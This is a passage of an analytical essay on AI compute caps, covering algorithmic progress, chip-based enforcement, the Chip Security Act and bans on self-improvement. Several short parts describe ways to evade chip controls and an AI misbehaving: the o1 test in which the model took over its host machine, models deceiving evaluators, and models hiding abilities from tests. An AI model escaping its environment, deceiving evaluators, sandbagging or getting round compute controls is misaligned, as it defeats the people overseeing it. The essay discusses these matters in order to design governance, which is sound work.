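To keep the cap as strict in effect as it would have been in March 2025, a regulator would have to lower it to the figures in the third column. At the 3-fold rate, the new limit would be less than a third of what Grok 4 used and about equal to Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. At the 6-fold rate, it would be below the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.5. The regulator could exempt those older models, whose developers used less efficient methods, by applying each reduction only to new training runs. But it would then need a reliable yearly estimate of algorithmic progress, and companies that publish little about their methods would have reason to understate that progress.

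The last column matters because the plan exempts small systems from strict liability up to 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 3-fold rate, a system small enough to be exempt could be as capable by spring 2027 as a system at the cap was when Aguirre wrote.

Aguirre concedes most of this. He says better algorithms may make a lower limit necessary, or may make the amount of computation largely irrelevant, in which case governments would need rules based on risk or capability instead. He thinks the caps would gain time, and that a few years would be valuable. But at these rates, a cap that nobody lowers loses most of its effect in about two years, and the agency that could lower it would exist only after the United States, China and other chip-making countries had negotiated a treaty.

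### Whether caps would slow algorithmic progress itself

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a cap might slow the progress that makes the cap less effective. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, tried to measure this effect. He listed 36 innovations that developers had used to pretrain two prominent open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their earlier versions. For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the speed of the hardware.

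The amounts are tiny compared with a frontier run. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no total compute because they made existing calculations more efficient without changing the result, though some needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, used hardware running at 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is among the larger figures on his list, but Aguirre's speed limit is two thousand times higher.

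Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. One cap limited a researcher's total operations to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and another limited the hardware to eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His method has errors in both directions. He leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and unpublished work, including everything companies keep secret, so researchers certainly used more compute than he records. But compute was plentiful, and under a cap they could have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones earlier. He also covers only pretraining, not the methods behind reasoning models.

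These errors hardly matter for Aguirre's caps. Barnett's caps limit the total compute a researcher may use in a given period or the total hardware they may own. Aguirre's apply to each model separately, so a company could legally run thousands of experiments just below 10²⁷ FLOP. The compute used in the experiments has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028 for innovations that need a significant amount. Even if unreported work made the true figure a hundred times higher, it would be a tenth of the cap, and spread over many runs. The plan would block only discoveries that require training a model above the cap. It would also give companies a stronger reason to do algorithmic research, since greater efficiency would be the only legal way to get more out of pretraining once they reached the cap.

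### Compute as a stand-in for danger

The dispute over compute as a measure of risk began with lower thresholds, which only require developers to report or evaluate their models. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to be useful. She points out that no government has justified its choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over any other figure. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and training totals omit what a model gains from extra computation while it runs. She also shows that small models increasingly beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion.

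That comparison is good evidence that thresholds become outdated, which is the erosion problem again. It doesn't show that, with the methods of any given year, more compute fails to produce a more capable model. Aya 23 is the newer model, its developers had better data and methods, and parameter count isn't the same as training compute.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in a paper the same year, but their argument supports less than Aguirre proposes. They argued that training compute is the best available first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and regulators can measure it early and verify it from outside. They also said that governments shouldn't use it by itself to decide what a developer must do. If a filter catches a harmless model, the evaluation that follows clears it, but a cap has no second stage, so a harmless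 model above 10²⁷ FLOP stays illegal. Below the cap, Aguirre's licensing tiers are a second stage, so that part of his scheme is close to theirs.

Hooker instead recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, together with an index of several measures of risk. This is a reasonable way to allocate a regulator's limited attention, but it would not work as a prohibition because the threshold would rise as the whole industry scaled up.

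Reasoning models have strengthened her case. Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that testers didn't judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. OpenAI's own measurements are stronger evidence. Pachocki published the company's results for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen (lower is better). GPT-4's log-perplexity was about 0.91, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it had hardly changed by GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

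Aguirre's version of the proxy handles this better than the thresholds Hooker criticised, because he counts post-training in the total and limits speed separately. But the 10²² FLOP that he thinks o3 may have used on one puzzle is only a hundred-thousandth of the training cap, so even lengthy reasoning barely affects the total. The speed limit restricts such reasoning only if it must also be fast. At a tenth of the limit, the same puzzle would take about 17 minutes and the answer would be just as good.

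Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. He reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below a log-perplexity of 0.8, and expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. Such a limit measures the result of pretraining, so it would tighten automatically as algorithms improved. For that reason, a staff member at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considers it much better than a limit on compute alone.

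A perplexity limit would be harder to enforce. Regulators can work out a run's compute in advance from the chips and the schedule, but perplexity can be measured only as the model trains. It also depends on the test text, and companies train on different mixtures of data. Pachocki also acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would have allowed GPT-5.2 and all the reasoning models OpenAI had built on similar pretraining.

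## Enforcing the caps through the chips

The main practical advantage of a compute limit is that governments can have part of the enforcement built into the chips. Aguirre wants a legal cap, backed by the chips' terms of use and by controls in the hardware. He argues that verifying it would require the cooperation of only a handful of large companies and no mass surveillance. ASML and TSMC dominate the manufacturing of advanced AI chips, and only a few companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design the chips and build them into working hardware. A regulator that can impose conditions on these companies can apply rules to nearly every large AI system before anyone switches it on.

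Chips spread out quickly after they are sold. Nvidia sells some directly, others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, and others through a few big distributors that supply many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Under US export law, Nvidia isn't responsible for what a reseller does with a chip unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert it. This is why Aguirre wants controls that stay with the chip.

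### A secret key in each chip

Each chip would hold a private key, a unique secret number that nobody can read out, and use it to sign messages. Anyone can check a signature against the matching public key, but only that chip could have produced it. Phones use similar hardware to install only approved software and to become unusable if stolen. A "governor" could use the keys to give a chip permissions and check its reports. Aguirre expects the company that sells the chips to be the governor by default, though others could take on or share the role.

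He notes that hardware companies already restrict their products remotely. Apple locks stolen devices, and IBM and Intel sell data-centre processors with features they unlock later. But these customers have little reason to break the lock. A company that wanted to train a forbidden model would have the chips in its own building, a large engineering staff and a great deal to gain.

### Geolocation

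To locate a chip, a server at a known place sends it a message, which the chip signs and returns. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how the server then checks the signature, to be sure which chip answered, and measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip satisfies

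d ≤ v × t / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum, so a chip whose reply reaches the server after 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. Light in optical fibre travels at about two thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. Aguirre's note on the method omits the return journey and would give 3,000 km, which is a valid limit but twice as wide as necessary.

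If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia, but it can't be in mainland China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km away. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum distance over fibre, so a chip that replies after 25 milliseconds could be up to 2,500 km away, which no longer rules out China.

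Indirect routes and busy networks also delay replies, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the chips. Even then, former engineer Tim Fist expects it to identify only the country a chip is in, according to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*.

The governor learns roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on and connected, but not what it is computing. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A chip that its owner keeps offline wouldn't reply, which should prompt an inspection.

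### Allow-listed connections

A chip with an allow-list would exchange data only with the chips on the list. The governor would set or approve the list, and so would know the size of the largest group of chips that can work together. The group's size matters because training a large model on many chips currently requires very fast connections between them.

Limiting group size restricts how fast a group of chips can train a model, but not the total computation it can use. A thousand H100s at full speed would take about 32 years to reach the training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, while 32,000 would take a year. If this were the only method, the governor would have to keep each group below about 32,000 H100s, or 13,000 of the newer B200s, to prevent year-long runs from exceeding the cap. That is about a third of the speed cap, and the maximum number of chips would have to fall with each faster generation.

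A developer could try to get around the list by training at several distant sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model on different data, and the developer would periodically average the copies' parameters. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits takes up 2 terabytes, which a line carrying 100 gigabits a second can transfer in 160 seconds. If the sites merged their copies once an hour, the transfers would take less than 5% of the time. Such a line would be too slow for ordinary training, which combines results after every step, often only seconds apart. Merging rarely may produce a worse model, and the seriousness of this loophole depends on how much worse the model would be at the scale of the cap.

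Splitting the run wouldn't make it legal, because Aguirre's count includes every computation that contributed to the model. But an allow-list couldn't detect the violation, since each group would stay within its permitted size. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that could help, in which a chip would encrypt a model's parameters before they left it, so that only approved chips could use them. Merging copies would then require the governor's approval. Until chips can do this, inspectors would have to notice that several large data centres were working on the same model.

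### Metered use

Metering works like prepaid electricity. The governor issues a signed licence for a certain amount of time or number of FLOP, and the chip counts down and stops at zero until it receives another. The governor learns how quickly each customer uses its allowance and can shut a system down by refusing to renew its licence.

With daily licences, 100,000 H100s would need about 116 renewals to reach the training cap, and the governor could ask what the run was for at each one. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could stop working unless they installed a firmware update every three months or so, an interval that could be shortened if necessary. In 90 days, the same 100,000 chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over three quarters of the cap. Short licences give the governor more control, but they also mean that a fault in its servers would soon stop every dependent chip, including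 those running hospital software.

The bigger problem is that a meter counts operations without recording which model they belong to. A cloud company running thousands of small jobs and a company training one enormous model could have the same reading. Since the caps apply to each model or output, a meter alone can't enforce them. Governments could instead cap each company's total, but that would be much stricter than what Aguirre proposes.

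### Speed limits

The governor could also keep a running system below a set number of FLOP/s. Aguirre suggests doing this with short allow-lists or "more sophisticated means" that he doesn't specify. Under the proposed speed cap, a list would permit up to 100,000 H100s or about 40,000 B200s. The governor would measure only the size of the group.

This could work for one very large model, whose parts need fast connections. It would do little about separate agents that cooperate by sending each other text. If 100,000 copies each write seven tokens a second, about the speed of human thought in Aguirre's estimates, they produce 700,000 tokens a second. At about four bytes a token, that is less than 3 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections could carry. To stop agents in different groups from cooperating, the governor would have to block even slow connections, and the chips could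 then hardly serve customers. So a large enough collection of agents could exceed the speed cap while every chip complied with its list.

### Attested training

The last mechanism links computation to a particular model. During training, the chips record the code, the data and the amount of compute, and sign the record. The governor receives a certificate, which needn't reveal trade secrets. Petrie and colleagues describe how chips could combine their records to prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of FLOP without disclosing the exact figure.

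Such a certificate could fill the gap left by the meter, but it proves only what went into the recorded run and would not count the compute used to train a teacher model on unmonitored chips. Petrie and colleagues also describe a broader claim, that a particular set of chips has never trained a model above a threshold, but it covers only those chips. Attestation would therefore enforce the cap only if nearly all large clusters had it and large models without a certificate were illegal.

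### Whether today's chips are enough

Aguirre writes that the relevant chips "already contain the hardware capabilities needed for a first version". For more detailed analysis, he refers to 2024 reports from RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), two American research organisations. Those reports examine technical feasibility mainly for US export controls, where the main concern is whether chips sold abroad reach unauthorised users. A compute cap must also restrain a chip's lawful owner, who may have government support.

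More recent work supports his claim for location and identity, but not for the caps themselves. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), some chips, such as the H100, seem to have protection against reinstalling old firmware, but this protection probably isn't secure enough, so governments might need new chips. The same study gives an estimate of two to four years for location checks based on response time. Avellar and Grunewald, writing in 2026 about export controls, think these checks could be ready in about one year and would be highly effective.

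| Function | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed proof of a chip's identity and firmware | Deployed on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips |
| Rough location from response times | Deployed in Nvidia's monitoring software |
| Location checks on H100s | Prototyped |
| Allow-lists, meters and speed limits that bind the owner | Designed |
| Attested training totals | Designed |

The deployed functions come from Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that Nvidia announced in December 2025 and released the following May. According to Nvidia, a program on the customer's computer collects measurements signed by the chip and sends them, daily or on demand, to be compared with the expected values. These checks confirm that a chip is genuine and its firmware unaltered. They don't cover H100s, though the software can monitor those in other ways. The program is read-only, so it can't slow or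 stop a chip, and it doesn't identify the model being trained. Its location estimates are about as accurate as looking up an internet address, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

The evidence for prototypes on H100s comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks. Alphabet may have gone further with its own chips. Two sources told Reuters that it tracks them across its data centres to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

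Petrie and colleagues' "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" shows how much remains to be built. They would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which would monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip and sign claims about it. The processor could also enforce rules, such as refusing large training runs without a licence. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

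*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that verification needs only an enclosure that shows evidence of tampering, so that nobody could secretly alter many chips, while guarantees about future use also require the chip to disable itself before an attacker can get around the rules. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect high physical security and sophisticated verification to take several years. Until then, a modified network card could do the second processor's job for a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. A regulator who began in late 2026 could therefore find and identify many chips fairly soon, but would need company records and inspections to enforce the 10²⁷ FLOP cap.

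### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have focused on tracking where chips are. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced AI chips to China. It would require chipmakers to verify the location of exported chips and report suspected diversion. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists three acceptable verification methods: inspections, sworn company statements, and signals from the chips. Chip signals are the hardest to evade, and in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found they were also the cheapest method.

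The act would give the government no way to switch off a diverted chip. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft excluded consumer hardware, prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process, and left performance throttling to a later feasibility study. The act applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not cover Colossus 2 in Memphis, whereas Aguirre's caps would apply equally to American companies at home.

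In August 2025, Nvidia objected to stronger controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The company cites the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. It also rejects the comparison with phones that Aguirre relies on, arguing that phone owners choose and control features such as remote wiping.

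This is a good argument against a secret switch, or one that a single organisation controls. It is much weaker against location checks, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that timing a chip's replies doesn't require a backdoor. The newsletter attributes Nvidia's wider opposition to fear of losing overseas customers' trust.

China's Cyberspace Administration had just given Nvidia reason to worry by summoning it over an alleged backdoor in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and demanding documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that any backdoor existed.

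In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who has designed chips, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm his account. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, which by then covered more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement made it hard for the industry to claim that rough location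 tracking was infeasible.

Smuggling cases have increased support for the act. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly showed inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. A visual inspection can miss a replica, but a replica can't sign a message with the real chip's key. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42–0 a week after the indictment. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly resigned over his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for suspected smuggling. Megaspeed says it follows the law.

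Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The version she describes would let exporters use either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it might not require anything new in the chips. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify its operating licence before connecting. This requirement would be close to Aguirre's off-switch, although Foster designed it to enforce export controls.

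### Chips outside the system

Even if every new chip had all five mechanisms, the chips already sold would not. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for 8-bit operations, today's chips will account for about 6% of it in three years. But a cap limits the absolute amount of computation, and 32,000 H100s can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. Colossus 2 alone has almost fifty times that capacity. Regulators would have to add seals, cameras and monitored network cards to existing data centres, as Petrie and colleagues propose, and keep inspecting the sites until the chips wear out.

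As computing gets cheaper, smaller groups of chips will matter for enforcement. Aguirre cites a study that found the cost of a given level of computing performance falls about 30% a year. At that rate, a cluster just fast enough to require reporting under his plan, which cost about $5 million in 2025, would cost about $140,000 ten years later, a price many small businesses could afford. He concedes that the hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small" and overlap with consumer equipment. Petrie and colleagues accept that chip controls can govern only the most compute-intensive AI, and that intelligence agencies would have to find dangerous groups using less computing power.

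Chips made outside the Western supply chain are a harder problem. Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has. Trade groups warn that tracking rules would discourage exports and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Congress is also trying to slow Chinese chipmaking. The Match Act, also in the defence package, would further restrict sales of manufacturing equipment by companies such as ASML.

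Such restrictions may gain time, but they can't put American controls into Chinese chips. Aguirre accepts that China and the United States must each decide for themselves not to build superintelligence. Petrie and colleagues note that even after an agreement, any country that can make its own chips could gradually leave it by producing some without the controls.

### The governor's power

A governor that can turn off the world's AI chips would itself be dangerous. Aguirre wants it to collect only usage data, not models or training data, and wants outsiders to be able to inspect the monitoring software. Usage data could still reveal when a company was preparing a major new model. He admits that a national version of the scheme "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation", though he prefers this to governments merging with the companies that build the most powerful AI. *Congress' proposed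 Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argues that even mandatory location checks would introduce weaknesses into the systems that use the chips.

Aguirre suggests requiring signatures from N of M governors so that no one party controls everything. Suppose there are five governors and a licence needs three signatures. Any three can then approve a training run, or block it by refusing to sign. If all five must sign, each of them can shut down everyone's chips. If two are enough, a pair can approve a run that the other three consider dangerous. In general, M − N + 1 governors can block a licence, so raising N makes reckless approval harder but malicious shutdown easier.

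Governments could avoid the shutdown risk by using the chips only for verification, with no power to stop a computation. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. But a company or country could then break the cap, and others would learn of it only while it was happening or afterwards.

Either version needs rivals to trust the same hardware, and China's suspicions about the H20 show how difficult that would be with a chip designed by an American company. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the designs, putting the factories under international supervision, and letting experts from each side take sample chips apart to check that they match the designs.

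## Compute caps compared with bans on properties such as self-improvement

A government that wants to stop superintelligence can limit an input that inspectors can measure, such as training compute, or ban a property of the system, such as improving itself without human help. A meter in a chip can count operations, but it can't detect whether the model running on the chip is helping to design a better one. Traffic law uses both methods. Cameras can enforce speed limits, but courts have to judge dangerous driving case by case.

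Aguirre mostly chooses to cap compute, which can be measured, because he wants prohibitions to be clear and enforceable. In a footnote to *Keep the Future Human*, he adds that it would also be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous kinds of AI. He lists self-replicating and evolving systems, systems designed to escape enclosure, systems that can autonomously self-improve, and "deliberately deceptive and malicious AI". The rest of the plan hardly uses this list. His licensing provision would prohibit intrinsically unsafe systems, but the table of tiers has no entry for them.

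The footnote's wording would matter a great deal in a statute. A ban on systems "designed to escape" would depend on the developer's purpose, so a company that trained a coding assistant and later found that it could escape from its test environment would not have broken the rule. If the law also banned systems that "can autonomously self-improve", the same company would break it as soon as its assistant had that ability, even if nobody had asked it to improve itself. "Deliberately deceptive" could refer to the developer's intentions or the system's behaviour. If it means behaviour, the ban might already cover some existing models, since Aguirre cites tests in which models deceived their evaluators.

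### The prohibitions in A Narrow Path

Aguirre also endorses a plan that relies much more on property bans, though he expects it to need even more political will than his own. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. Its first phase is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and has four conditions:

- No AI system may improve other AI systems.
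- No AI system may be capable of breaking out of its environment.
- No AI system may be "unbounded", meaning that its developer can't say in advance what it will and won't be able to do.
- No AI system may become general and intelligent enough to reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, explains the conditions in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He treats the first two as foundations for the rest, because a system that could improve itself or escape would make every other limit useless. His example of escape is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI tested in 2024 with a computer-security puzzle. The puzzle was broken, so o1 gained control of the machine hosting the puzzle, started a fresh copy and solved that instead. Miotti counts this as breaking through one boundary, although o1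 never left the server. He expects that people will always argue about such cases, and he wants outside inspectors to decide them.

The ban on unbounded systems may be the strictest of the four. A network trained only on scans of tumours is easy to bound, and so is AlphaFold, which can only predict protein structures. Miotti thinks a general system could also count as bounded if its developer could rule out each dangerous ability, perhaps by showing that the training data contained no chemistry. But he says developers still discover new abilities in their models up to a year after testing them. If so, the ban would allow few current general models, however little compute they used.

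In *The Direct Institutional Plan*, a later campaign document, ControlAI asks governments to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence. Because the ban covers only deliberate development, it is easy to apply while companies announce superintelligence as their goal, but they could easily avoid it by no longer saying so. This makes ControlAI's other requests more important. It would prohibit precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking, and require companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden abilities.

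ControlAI's Miotti calls compute the best available proxy for intelligence and compares it to the uranium that nuclear inspectors track. But he objects to relying on compute limits alone, because better training methods and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without a larger training run.

### A ban on the outcome

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has moved towards campaigning for a ban on a specific outcome. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* that FLI's polling found 64% agreement with the call and 5% support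 for the status quo.

The Statement describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This works poorly as a legal test, because nobody can confirm that a system meets the description until somebody has built it. Aguirre calls building first and judging the danger afterwards "a dangerous road". The Statement also doesn't specify who would determine that a consensus exists, or how much public support is enough. FLI presents it as a way to make opposition to a rush towards superintelligence common knowledge, which doesn't require legal precision. A law based on it would need a second rule that applied before superintelligence was built, such as a compute cap or a ban on a precursor.

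### Restrictions on research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict both the size of training runs and research that makes them more efficient. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and a tenth of the level at which he would only require a report. It would rule out any new model trained on as much compute as GPT-4, or even as much as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models.

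Even a limit this low would weaken over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then in a little more than six years a run at their limit would match a 10²⁷ FLOP run using today's methods. A study of past innovations by Peter Barnett, one of the four authors, suggested that compute caps alone would do little to slow algorithmic progress.

The proposal limits AI research directly, for three reasons. First, steady progress keeps shrinking the clusters that inspectors must watch, until home computers become dangerous, and monitoring those would be difficult and undesirable. Second, progress can jump with little warning. The Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the average rate. Third, somebody might find an approach other than deep learning that needs far less compute.

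Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think inspectors could verify the restriction because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would also check that training runs between the two thresholds used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research, so inspectors could detect some violations through training runs, which are easier to find than ideas.

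Monitoring would not reveal everything, because the agreement would let people own up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Running at full speed, these chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, enough for small experiments with new methods.

### Four tests for a prohibition

| | Compute cap | Ban on self-improvement | Ban on superintelligence | Limits on research |
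|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a law define a violation? | Yes, after agreeing how to count | Clearly only in extreme cases | Only once the system exists | Partly, through a list of approved methods |
| Can outsiders see it? | Often, from chips, power use and records | Rarely, without access to the developer | Through tests, after development | Sometimes, through informants and inspections |
| Does it survive better algorithms? | Only if the limit keeps falling | The definition does, but violations get easier to hide | The same as for self-improvement | It slows the algorithms themselves |
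| What harmless work does it affect? | Little at 10²⁷ FLOP | Possibly coding help and synthetic data | Almost none | Much research on general AI |

Caps clearly do better on the first test. Two rules for counting compute can give totals that differ by a factor of two for the same model, but a standards body can choose one before anyone starts a run. No comparable body could settle what "improving" an AI means, so developers would learn the limits from court decisions, probably years after they had acted.

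The second test also favours caps, though less than it seems, since today's compute thresholds rely on developers' own reports. Even a model's developer may not know its properties, because nobody can read a model's abilities from its weights. The best available method is to set the model tasks and see how it does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that most of the 12 companies whose policies it compares define dangerous capability thresholds and use such evaluations to check whether their models have reached them. A regulator could adopt these tests, which is good evidence that property rules are workable. But when a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, the testers may have missed it, or the model may be hiding it. A law that banned an ability would also give companies a reason not to look hard for it.

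Property bans do better on the third test, because a system that redesigns itself without supervision violates the ban whether it runs on ten chips or a hundred thousand. But enforcement is still a problem. A reader of ControlAI's announcement objected that monitoring large data centres doesn't easily block algorithmic progress, and the same objection applies to property bans if inspectors find suspect systems by looking for large data centres.

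Which harmless work a ban would affect depends on how the law defines the forbidden conduct. ControlAI limits its ban on AI improving AI to "found systems", which developers find through mathematical optimisation instead of writing by hand. Miotti's examples of permitted activities include people improving AI, ordinary programs optimising other ordinary programs, and using AI to design chips. But another reader of *A Narrow Path* pointed out that "found systems" would include nearly all useful AI today, such as ChatGPT. That makes the exemption look much smaller, since it covers traditional software but doesn't settle which uses of ChatGPT count as improving an AI.

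Read literally, Miotti's rule would forbid distillation, an ordinary way to make models cheaper, because the teacher and the student are both found systems. Lawmakers could exempt students that are weaker than their teachers, but they would then need to compare the two models' abilities and would face the measurement problem that a compute cap avoids.

### Where a ban on self-improvement would start

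AI can contribute to its successor in very different degrees, and the rules draw their lines at different points:

| The AI's part in developing its successor | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre's footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the developers' meetings | Allowed | Allowed |
| Designing chips | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing code that researchers specify and check | Unclear | Allowed |
| Writing most of the code and running experiments for researchers | Forbidden | Allowed if the system couldn't do it alone |
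| Choosing the experiments and training the successor alone | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The third and fourth rows matter most because companies already do this kind of work. Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI said they used their own models to speed up the engineers building the next ones. A year later, Scher and colleagues reported that some major technology companies claimed AI wrote a substantial fraction of their code. The typical case Miotti wants to prevent is GPT-4 giving considerable help with the development of GPT-5. If writing code counts as considerable help, his ban would require companies to give up a normal part of their work.

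The plan's test is whether the AI has a major role. It exempts trivial functions and typo corrections, and forbids a language model from optimising its own parameters. Most use falls between these examples. If a programmer accepts a function from an AI and edits two lines, the AI may have saved ten minutes or made the experiment possible. One reader of the announcement predicted that the condition would be either too unpopular to introduce or too weak to be useful. The prediction is persuasive for a ban that depends on judging individual pieces of code, but less so for the last row of the table, where a company has handed over decisions as well as coding.

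Aguirre's line is much higher, so his ban may come too late. By his own account, the runaway in capability has arguably already begun. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) calls the point when AI agents have strong autonomous research and engineering skills a natural deadline for putting safety, security and governance measures in place. A ban that took effect only then would leave no margin. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier for a related reason. Once such a model exists, its owner can use it to find more efficient algorithms and get around hardware limits. Governments would then have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which requires more invasive measures. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

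Aguirre's compute accounting would partly limit self-improvement, though he doesn't point this out. If an AI writes the training code for its successor and no person changes it significantly, his recursive count adds all of the older model's training compute to the new one's. Suppose that each model needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of its own and develops the next without human help. The totals for the first three generations would be 3, 6 and 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the cap would block the fourth, at 1.2 × 10²⁷. The chain would stop sooner if the models used much compute on experiments.

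A recursive compute count is a weak limit on small models. With 10²⁵ FLOP each, nearly a hundred generations would fit under the cap, and each might be more efficient than the last. A person could also break the chain of counted compute by rewriting enough of the code. Applying the terms "major role", "considerable help" and "significant change" requires judging how much of the work a human did, and both a property ban and a recursive compute count depend on that judgment.

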